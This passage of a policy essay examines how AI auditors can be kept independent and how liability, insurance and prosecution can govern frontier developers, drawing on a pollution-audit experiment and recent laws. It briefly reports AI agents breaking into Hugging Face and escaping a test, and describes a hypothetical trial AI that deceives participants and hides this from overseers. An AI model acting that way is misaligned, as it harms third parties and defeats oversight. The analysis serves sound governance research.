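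Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the main thing a state enforcing SB 53 would need to know.

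Under Apollo's terms for interviews, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing an employee's mistake as fact. It also means that an engineer's remark that a test was rushed may never appear in the report, although Apollo can disclose that it asked for an attestation and OpenAI declined. OpenAI can also redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

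## Who should choose, pay and supervise the auditor?

Outside evaluators worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 because the companies agreed to let them in. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the work continues, CalMatters reports. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, so the pressure doesn't always succeed. But a law that relies on audits has to work even when auditors give in to that pressure.

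Suppose an auditor discovers a serious violation at a developer from which it expects $5 million of profit in future years. If a bad report brings a 60% chance of losing the client, honesty costs the auditor $3 million on average (0.60 × 5). A false report would cost it $20 million in lost business if somebody exposed it, but with a 5% chance of exposure the expected loss is only $1 million. The auditor does better by reporting honestly only if

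chance of exposure × loss if exposed > chance of losing the client × value of the client's future work

In this example, the chance of exposure has to be above 15% (3 ÷ 20). If the developer couldn't replace the auditor, the threshold would be zero, so even a small chance of exposure would be enough.

Credit ratings show the same pattern. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

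Auditors also have a reason to be strict, because a lax audit can damage their reputation. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. An auditor with a good reputation has more to lose if a lax audit is exposed, but that deters it only if exposure is reasonably likely.

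### An experiment with polluting factories

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. Since 1996, many highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who visit for about a day in each of three seasons and send their readings to the state's pollution board. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

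The audits were nearly worthless. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for one on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so auditors often skipped measurements. The pollution board trusted the reports so little that its review of them was mostly a formality.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them had their audits under new rules:

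- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

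Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than a very low reading from a dirty factory might have. The new rules reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and comparing each firm's audits under the two sets gave the same result, so the improvement came from the rules and not from a better selection of firms.

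About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The dirtiest factories, which the pollution board punished most severely, made most of the reductions. The board sometimes ordered them to close or cut off their electricity. An honest audit is unlikely to change a company's behaviour if nobody acts on the findings.

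The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They had reasons to think the changes depended on each other. Higher fees alone wouldn't stop a factory from paying for a false report, and repeat visits would do little if an auditor could still win clients by being lenient. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors without enough money to take the measurements.

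### From smoke to AI safety

AI auditing has the same conflict of interest, and Gujarat's experience suggests that regulators should not rely on certificates and formal penalties to control it. Regulators in either industry should also be suspicious of unusually cheap audits.

Repeat visits are much harder to copy for AI. A factory's smoke has a legal limit, and a second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same kind of instrument, but there is no such instrument for AI safety. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. If two auditors disagree about whether a developer's monitoring is adequate, both may be honest, so a regulator can't simply pay a bonus to the more accurate one.

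A second auditor could recheck some of an AI auditor's work, just as it could recheck a smoke measurement. It could check whether the company ran the tests it reported, whether repeating a test gives a similar score, and whether staff answered alarms within the promised time. For judgements that are harder to repeat, Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical idea from a 2012 paper by Rahman, in which the person who hired a monitor secretly changes something to see if the monitor reports it. A regulator could arrange with a few of a developer's employees to switch off an alarm, or to train a model to conceal an ability, and see whether the auditor noticed. An auditor who found the planted fault might still miss a natural one, but missing an easy planted fault would suggest that the audit was weak.

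Gujarat also had far more auditors and companies. It had 42 audit firms in the first year, enough to assign them at random, and hundreds of factories, enough for a cluster of readings just below the limit to stand out. No such pattern would be visible with five developers. Random assignment is also less useful when there are only two or three auditors, because each can expect to audit the same company again.

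### The current designs

Illinois will be the first American state to make large frontier developers hire an auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. California has set up a system for approving auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one. The federal FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of audit, one of whether a developer follows its framework and another of whether its precautions are good enough.

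| | Illinois: SB 315 | California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with audits from January 1, 2028 | Law, but audits are voluntary | Bill | Bill |
| Who needs an audit | Large developers, every year | Nobody | Large developers, every year | Very large developers, with a report at least every six months |
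| Who appoints the auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, from a list of licensed organisations |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer hires the verifier, under federal rules on conflicts of interest |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the framework and publication duties, and internal controls | Controls needed to comply with state law; designated auditors also have expertise in assessing risk | Compliance with the framework, and internal controls | Whether the framework and other precautions are adequate |
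| Who sees the report | The public and the state, with redactions | Developer | The public and officials, with redactions | Commerce Department and developer, at the same time |
| What can follow a bad report | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No automatic penalty, but it may matter in a lawsuit | A fine of up to $1 million per violation per day | Corrections, which regulations could make compulsory |
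| Who supervises the auditor | No licensing body | State agency | No licensing body | Commerce Department |

All four designs let the developer choose its auditor. SB 315, SB 813 and the federal compliance audit forbid payments that depend on the result, and SB 315 also forbids the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. But in the example above, the auditor's fee didn't depend on the result, and the $3 million came from the prospect of future work, which these bans don't affect. SB 315's audit clause doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor or how quickly it can replace one. Even the rules that failed in Gujarat had a three-year limit on keeping the same auditor.

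SB 315 also gives the developer a good deal of control over the report. The engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, required the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency agency could ask to see the report, but that copy could be redacted too. The developer had to keep the full version for as long as a frontier model was in use plus five years. An official who suspected that a redaction hid a violation might need an investigation to see the redacted text.

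In Illinois, the auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, including the framework it wrote for itself. A developer with a vague framework could pass easily. The auditor must also assess internal controls, such as whether a senior person has the authority to make staff follow the framework, and this assessment may reveal more than the verdict on compliance.

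California, by contrast, regulated auditors first. Governor Newsom signed both laws on September 9, 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register of AI auditors and a way for anyone to report an auditor's misconduct. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without registering. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register and refer it to the Attorney General. According to the official digest, the auditor gives its report to the company. The digest mentions no duty to publish it.

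AB 1405 also forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have extended the ban for 12 months after the audit. Without that period, an engineer may write the report while thinking about applying for a job with the developer. A longer ban would better protect independence, but it could deter people from becoming auditors when the companies pay well and recruit constantly.

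Under California's SB 813 (CalMatters, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations", which must show that they can assess risk and choose suitable methods for doing so. The agency will develop procedures for suspending or removing these organizations for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Each organization will report yearly on its methods and funding. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of their work, so the agency may have little evidence of which organizations are too lenient.

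The September executive order brought much of this forward. SB 813 gave the agency until January 1, 2028 to set its criteria, but the order calls for them by May 1, 2027. The agency must also complete key work on the register by December 1, 2027, a year ahead of the statute, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029 (Mondaq, 2026).

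The experts Newsom convened would go much further. In November they recommended compulsory independent testing, licences that the state could revoke, and standards set by the state. They also asked California to consider assigning auditors itself, the change most like Gujarat's. They recommended a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge could discourage companies from buying audits if they remained voluntary, so it makes more sense if audits are compulsory. The legislature has not yet acted on any of these recommendations.

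The FRONTIER Act is further from becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that six House members introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23 and that the House referred it to two committees the same day. Congress had not passed it by late November. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill's audit requirement in September, the first time the company had supported a federal mandate of this kind.

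The compliance audit in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles the one in Illinois, but the penalties could be far larger. Each day that a violation continues would count separately, so a developer that ignored part of its framework for 60 days could face penalties of up to $60 million. The audit would cover any frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. The auditor could question staff and examine systems as well as documents. The bill's general clause on redactions would require the developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of whatever it publishes, but the audit clause mentions only a redacted copy. Congress would need to settle which clause applies.

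The bill's licensed verifiers would examine developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, and decide whether their precautions are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. No instrument measures that, and a biased answer would be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. Who appoints the auditor therefore matters more here than in a compliance audit, where a second auditor could check much of the evidence.

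### What a California audit is worth in court

If an AI model causes harm and the victim sues its developer in California, SB 813 would make an audit that followed a standard identified by the state "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can use the audit as evidence that it was careful, but the court can still rule against the developer. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning of this wording is unclear, and courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

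Earlier versions of SB 813 offered developers much more. One made certification of a model an affirmative defence, which would have let its developer avoid liability. A later version created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, so the victim would have had to produce evidence that it hadn't.

These differences affect what a developer would pay for a lenient auditor. Suppose a developer expects to pay $40 million in damages without an audit. A certificate would be worth $40 million if it were a complete defence, $20 million if it created a presumption of care that halved the expected damages, and $5 million if the enacted wording reduced them by an eighth. The weaker, enacted wording is sensible while nobody knows how good the auditors will be, but it gives developers less reason to buy an audit that California doesn't require.

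An audit can also hurt a developer in court. Under AB 1405, the report must describe the deficiencies an auditor finds and how to correct them, and the auditor must keep it for at least ten years. If a developer ignored a warning and the fault later injured someone, the victim's lawyer could try to use the report as evidence. A developer that expects an unfavorable report may therefore prefer not to have an audit, which is a good argument for making audits compulsory.

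### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private organisations to regulate AI companies. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and the private regulators would decide how to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its requirements, but could choose which. The regulators would compete to meet the government's goals at the lowest cost to their clients. The government would supervise them and withdraw licences from those that failed.

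A private regulator in this system audits developers and also writes the detailed requirements that a legislature doesn't know how to write. It can change those requirements as soon as the technology changes. It can pay engineers more than a government agency usually can, and competition gives it a reason to invest in better tests.

SB 813 began as something close to this. Its early versions would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies whose plans ensured acceptably low risk, and those bodies could have certified models and withdrawn certificates. In the version Newsom signed, they became auditors that nobody has to hire. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Hadfield was one of the experts who wrote November's recommendations, so the idea may return. The nearest American equivalent is now the FRONTIER Act's licensed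 verifiers, who would propose their own methods for federal approval and recommend corrections.

Companies that choose their own regulator will be tempted to choose a lenient one, so the government must be able to tell which regulators are lenient. Accident records can show this when accidents are frequent, as with car crashes, but catastrophes are too rare. If a lenient regulator allowed a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, it would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), and its record would then look as good as a strict competitor's. A government would have to judge private regulators by near misses, planted faults and repeated tests instead. This requires some of the technical expertise that governments lack, which was one reason for using private regulators.

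The FRONTIER Act would help with part of this problem by giving verifiers a reason to report bad news. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient correction that the developer failed to make. This incentive is weaker if the verifier has only two clients and expects one to leave over a bad report, because it may worry less about an unlikely loss of its licence than about the likely loss of half its income.

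### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. The Trump administration obtained voluntary pledges from AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. California Governor Gavin Newsom asked in an executive order whether the state should require embedded auditors, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

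An evaluator who spends months inside a company can see how people actually work, but may start to see problems from the company's point of view. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each replacement would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

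Embedded evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Public evidence doesn't establish why they lost their jobs, but a company could prevent such doubts by stating in writing what staff may tell an evaluator. A law could also protect anyone who answers an auditor's questions truthfully.

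The companies and evaluators also disagreed about who controls the findings. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters reported on October 13, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought strict control over publication as recently as October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have changed.

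Anthropic told Reuters that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

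Anthropic's distinction is understandable, since it has less reason to trust an unfamiliar firm with its secrets. But a new evaluator has the most to gain from pleasing the company. If it must write several reports that Anthropic approves before it can publish freely, it may learn to avoid conclusions that Anthropic dislikes. Readers would also struggle to tell which reports had needed approval unless the evaluator disclosed this in each one.

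When information is both a trade secret and evidence of risk, someone other than the company can decide what to publish. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The verifier would also have to describe any serious limits on its access. Officials could then read the whole report even if parts were withheld from the public to keep trade secrets from competitors, and the law could let officials reject redactions that merely hid bad news.

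### Independence with few auditors

Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would be hard to do well in frontier AI now. CNBC describes the auditing field as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These groups also have different skills, so an auditor picked at random might be good at testing models for deception when the job is to check whether staff follow a security policy.

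Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, and a rule that excluded all of them would leave auditors who were independent but easy to mislead. According to Mondaq, AB 1405 compromises by barring people from an audit if they were responsible for its subject at the same company in the previous 12 months. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed narrowing the choice further, by stopping evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. With three suitable groups, three developers could then employ all of them, leaving nobody to check the evaluators' work or compare practices across companies.

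Other parts of the Gujarat scheme don't need many auditors. A state could charge developers a fee and pay auditors from a common fund, at a rate that covers a thorough audit. The developer could choose from a list of qualified auditors, which would keep some of the benefits of choice, such as matching an auditor's skills to the company. The appointment would last for a fixed term of perhaps three years, and only the state could dismiss the auditor during that time. The auditor would still want to be chosen again at the end of the term, so the state should make the next appointment itself or require the developer to change auditors.

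A guaranteed income would also help new auditors enter the field. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is partly money and that evaluators need a viable business model. In Gujarat, once the pay covered the work, more auditors applied than the researchers could use. Attracting new auditors will take longer in AI, where they have to hire people whom the developers also want.

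Auditors lose less access by being independent when the law guarantees them entry, because they no longer depend on the developer inviting them back. Illinois will give its auditors access to all reasonably necessary materials, though developers can forbid copying and restrict note-taking. An auditor with a secure appointment could report that a developer had used those restrictions to make the audit difficult, while an auditor hoping for another contract might accept the limited access as sufficient.

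## What can liability after harm do that rules cannot?

Safety rules, disclosure duties and audits only work if someone outside the company knows what to ask for. Liability for harm doesn't require this, because a developer that must pay for whatever damage its models do has a reason to use everything it knows about them. In the earlier example, full liability for a $200 million harm led the developer to install a $10 million safeguard that the state didn't need to know about, which cut the chance of the harm from 20% to 5%.

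Liability also rewards a developer for finding precautions that nobody has thought of. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that rules are good at making companies adopt established safety practices but poor at making them look for new ones. This matters in AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe.

Tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them or damage their property, already applies to AI developers. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that it imposes a general duty to take reasonable care. SB 53 imposes no such duty. They still think tort law should only support regulation, while Weil would put it at the centre.

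### Shavell's four tests

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. For frontier AI, these factors lead to different conclusions for ordinary harms, such as a break-in at one company, and for catastrophes.

| Test | Liability works better if | Ordinary harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
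| Who knows more about the risk? | The company does | Favours liability | Unclear, because nobody knows much |
| Can the company pay? | Its assets exceed the harm | Favours liability for the largest developers | Favours regulation |
| Might the company escape a suit? | Victims can find out who harmed them | Depends on the harm | Favours regulation if courts stop working |
| What does the system cost to run? | Harm is rare and lawsuits are simple | Depends on the harm | Matters little beside the harm itself |

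The developer's knowledge is the best argument for liability, but a developer can also be wrong. Suppose five companies could each release a similar model for a profit of $30 million, and the expected harm from each model is $40 million. The companies estimate that harm at $10 million, $25 million, $40 million, $55 million and $70 million. Their average estimate is right, but the two most optimistic companies release their models even though the expected harm from each exceeds the profit. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the value of the prize. A rule that binds every company doesn't depend on the most optimistic company's judgement.

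Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that liability costs nothing to administer until someone is hurt, while a regulator has to be paid every year. This advantage is smaller in frontier AI than elsewhere, because there are only a few developers to supervise and a single lawsuit can occupy experts for years.

Shavell concluded in 1983 that liability should mainly govern accidents that typically lead to lawsuits, while serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct regulation. By that reasoning, frontier developers should be subject to both liability and regulation, because the same model can cause either kind of harm.

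### When the company can't pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it owes. If the developer in the example has only $50 million in assets, it pays $50 million of a $200 million harm and the victims bear the rest. The safeguard then lowers its expected payment from $10 million (0.20 × 50) to $2.5 million (0.05 × 50). The $7.5 million saving is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer skips the safeguard. As with partial damages, the safeguard is worth buying only if the developer has at least about $67 million at stake.

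Developers will buy more expensive precautions only if they have more to lose. If the safeguard cost $25 million, society would still gain from it, because it prevents $30 million of expected harm. But only a developer with more than about $167 million to lose (25 ÷ 0.15) would buy it.

The biggest developers can pay for most accidents. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, puts the company's value at more than $850 billion. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* cites a report that Anthropic could sell shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. If each death cost a company $10 million, a company worth $850 billion could pay for 85,000 deaths. A pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, but that company would stand to lose less than a tenth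 of that amount.

A company's valuation can also disappear. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots and was once worth more than $1 billion, declared bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Families had sued it over the deaths of children who used the service. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, pending court approval. A few large verdicts could exceed that sum, and families with unpaid claims would have to share it with the company's other creditors. Buyers in such sales generally take over a business without its old debts, so the service can continue while the victims go unpaid. It isn't clear how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy, and Character.AI was far smaller than a frontier developer. But a startup with a powerful model and little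 revenue could be in the same position.

One remedy is to make a richer party liable too, such as a parent company that controls the developer. Families suing Character.AI also sued Google, which had hired its founders and licensed its technology. Shavell discusses another remedy, a tax equal to the expected harm. The developer with $50 million could afford this tax, which would be $40 million without the safeguard and $10 million with it, and would install the safeguard to save the difference. But the state would have to calculate the expected harm in advance, which requires information it lacks.

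### When nobody sues

A developer may also escape paying because victims don't know who harmed them. Hugging Face, for instance, couldn't tell whose agents had broken in until OpenAI came forward. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank password, and the victim may never discover that AI was involved, let alone which model. Omohundro adds in *Regulating AGI* that anyone can modify a model with freely available weights and run it anonymously.

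Suppose only 30% of harms lead to payment. The safeguard now saves the developer $9 million (0.30 × 0.15 × 200), so it skips the safeguard even if it could pay in full. Shavell's solution is to divide the harm by the chance of having to pay:

damages = 200 ÷ 0.30 ≈ $667 million

The developer then expects to pay for exactly the harm it causes, which gives it the right incentive for every precaution. Damages of about $222 million would be enough to make it buy this safeguard. Neither amount works if the company has only $50 million, because it cannot pay more than it has. Higher damages can therefore make up for harm that never leads to a lawsuit only if the developer can pay them.

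The state could instead make harms easier to trace. In this example, the developer installs the safeguard once the chance of paying damages exceeds one in three, so a law requiring companies to log what their agents do might be enough. This would also avoid imposing enormous damages on the few companies that victims can identify.

Even a victim who knows that AI was involved may be unable to prove which company's model it was. Courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If an attacker used one of three companies' models, and each is equally likely, the probability for each company is only a third, so none pays. Courts have sometimes made each defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it was responsible, which in this example would be a third of the damages. Shavell shows that this can restore the right incentives, but the court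 has to estimate the probabilities correctly.

### Negligence and strict liability

Most tort claims are for negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In theory, both rules lead the developer to install the safeguard. Under negligence, it does so because spending $10 million avoids expected damages of $40 million.

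In a negligence case, a court has to work out which precautions were worth taking and then establish which ones the developer took. Under strict liability, it has to establish only the harm and its cause. Shavell points out that the negligence standard leaves out any part of care that a court can't observe. If a court can confirm that a monitoring system existed but not whether staff took its alarms seriously, negligence liability gives the developer no reason to take them seriously. Strict liability does, because the developer has to pay for accidents that result from ignored alarms.

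Negligence also encourages developers to release too many models. Suppose a model would earn its developer $15 million before the cost of the safeguard. A careful developer spends $10 million on the safeguard, owes nothing for the remaining harm and keeps $5 million, so it releases the model. But the model still causes expected harm of $10 million (0.05 × $200 million), so society loses $5 million overall. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that loss and wouldn't release the model.

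Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many tort scholars expect negligence to be usually impossible to prove in AI cases, because it is so hard to see how the systems reach decisions. Weil, summarizing his own research in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, adds that the victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that not releasing the model doesn't count as one. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that negligence liability could also discourage companies from investigating risks, since a victim's lawyer could use the results. They suggest requiring the investigations by law or using strict liability for some risks.

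American courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, but they rarely add to the list. They could also treat AI models as products, and some states' product liability rules are stricter than ordinary negligence.

The main objection to strict liability is that it could discourage useful AI whose benefits go mostly to people other than the developer. Weil answers that governments can subsidise those benefits directly without letting companies impose risks on others. Geistfeld raises the less familiar objection that strict liability would make many people pay twice for much of the same cover, once through their existing injury insurance and again through higher prices. They could end up worse off even if AI became somewhat safer. This is a serious argument about common injuries that people insure against anyway,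 but it has little bearing on a catastrophe.

### Damages for catastrophes that nearly happened

No court can collect $1 trillion from a bankrupt company, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no courts. Weil therefore proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. The charge would be punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

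In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation, so the developer would pay for the whole expected harm.

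American law is an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislation is the most likely way to introduce his proposal, but a statute can't override a constitutional limit.

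A jury would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil concedes that this is very difficult, but replies that regulators have to make the same estimate when they decide how strict a rule should be, and with less evidence, since a jury has seen how the system failed. This is a fair point about timing, but two expert witnesses could easily disagree by a factor of 100, which in this example is the difference between $2 billion and $20 million.

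The example also leaves out the chance that no smaller accident occurs. If there is a 10% chance of an accident that leads to a lawsuit, a $2 billion award adds $200 million to the developer's expected costs. The award would have to be $20 billion to make the developer take the full risk into account. Weil accepts that the scheme works poorly if companies expect smaller accidents to be rare. He also sees a danger that companies would prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the large risk, so he would limit punitive damages to cases where the same precautions reduce both.

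### Compulsory insurance

Weil also proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities. A company could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money for the company to cover itself. The risk would then be judged by someone more cautious than the two optimistic developers in the earlier example, and the developer would have to pay for it before any harm occurs.

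The effect of insurance on care depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose the developer with $50 million has to buy cover for the full $200 million. If the insurer can check for the safeguard, it charges $10 million with it and $40 million without it, ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit. The safeguard saves the developer $30 million in premiums, so the developer installs it. If the insurer can't check, it charges the same price either way, and the safeguard saves the developer nothing. Without insurance, the safeguard would have cut the developer's expected liability by $7.5 million. Shavell therefore warns that compulsory insurance can reduce care when insurers can't observe it. To check for safeguards, insurers would need much the same access as auditors.

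Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told California's advisers that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that owes nothing for the harm it causes has little to insure.

Insurers are moving away from covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Those policies cover businesses in general, and a specialised market for developers might still emerge. But if a law required cover that nobody sold, only companies rich enough to insure themselves could deploy models, and no insurer would check their judgement. A lower requirement would be easier to meet but would leave the largest harms uncovered.

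### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Sam Altman as a defendant. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* lists claims that include negligence, strict liability for a defective design, deceptive practices and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety evaluation into a week to release the model before a Google launch. A negligence claim needs to prove conduct like this, which regulators struggle to see.

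Florida wants penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer-protection law. A New Mexico jury recently found 75,000 violations in a similar case against Meta. The same number in Florida could cost OpenAI $750 million, or 750 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. That would still be less than 0.1% of OpenAI's $850 billion value.

It took more than three months just to settle which court would hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court in July, and a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In the meantime, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

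In late September the state also asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Such an order would make the lawsuit much more like regulation. A court can award damages by looking back at one accident, but it would need the same knowledge as a regulator to decide which guardrails are good enough, and it would have fewer engineers to advise it.

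Private claimants face other obstacles. Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a gunman who had used ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In November it asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Courts often excuse a company from liability for someone else's crime if it couldn't have foreseen the crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues think AI companies will find this hard to argue because the companies themselves have warned about misuse. A federal judge in Florida did treat Character.AI's app as a product in May 2025, at least for claims about its design, but other courts don't have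 to follow that ruling.

### The FTC and computer-crime law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, has demanded records from OpenAI and Anthropic on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later sought testimony from Anthropic executives. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI for consumer-protection violations the day before.

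The FTC can investigate without waiting for an injured person to sue. If a company advertised a safeguard that its records show it didn't have, the agency could bring a deception case without deciding how much care was enough. Its power is weaker against a company that was careless but made no such claim.

Computer-crime law is hard to apply to the summer's break-ins, although a person who did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face could go to prison. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack, and the law doesn't treat a model as an employee whose intentions count as the company's. Victims can sue under the same act, but not for negligently designed software.

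Each incident would strengthen a prosecutor's argument, because a company that has watched its agents escape from one test and runs another with the same weak barriers can't easily say that it didn't know what might happen. Even so, a company can know about a risk without intending the break-in. Congress could make it a crime to run agents recklessly, and the threat of prison would deter managers whose company couldn't pay damages. But prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what those managers knew, which is harder than proving harm and cause in a strict-liability case.

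### What lawsuits bring out, and what settlements hide

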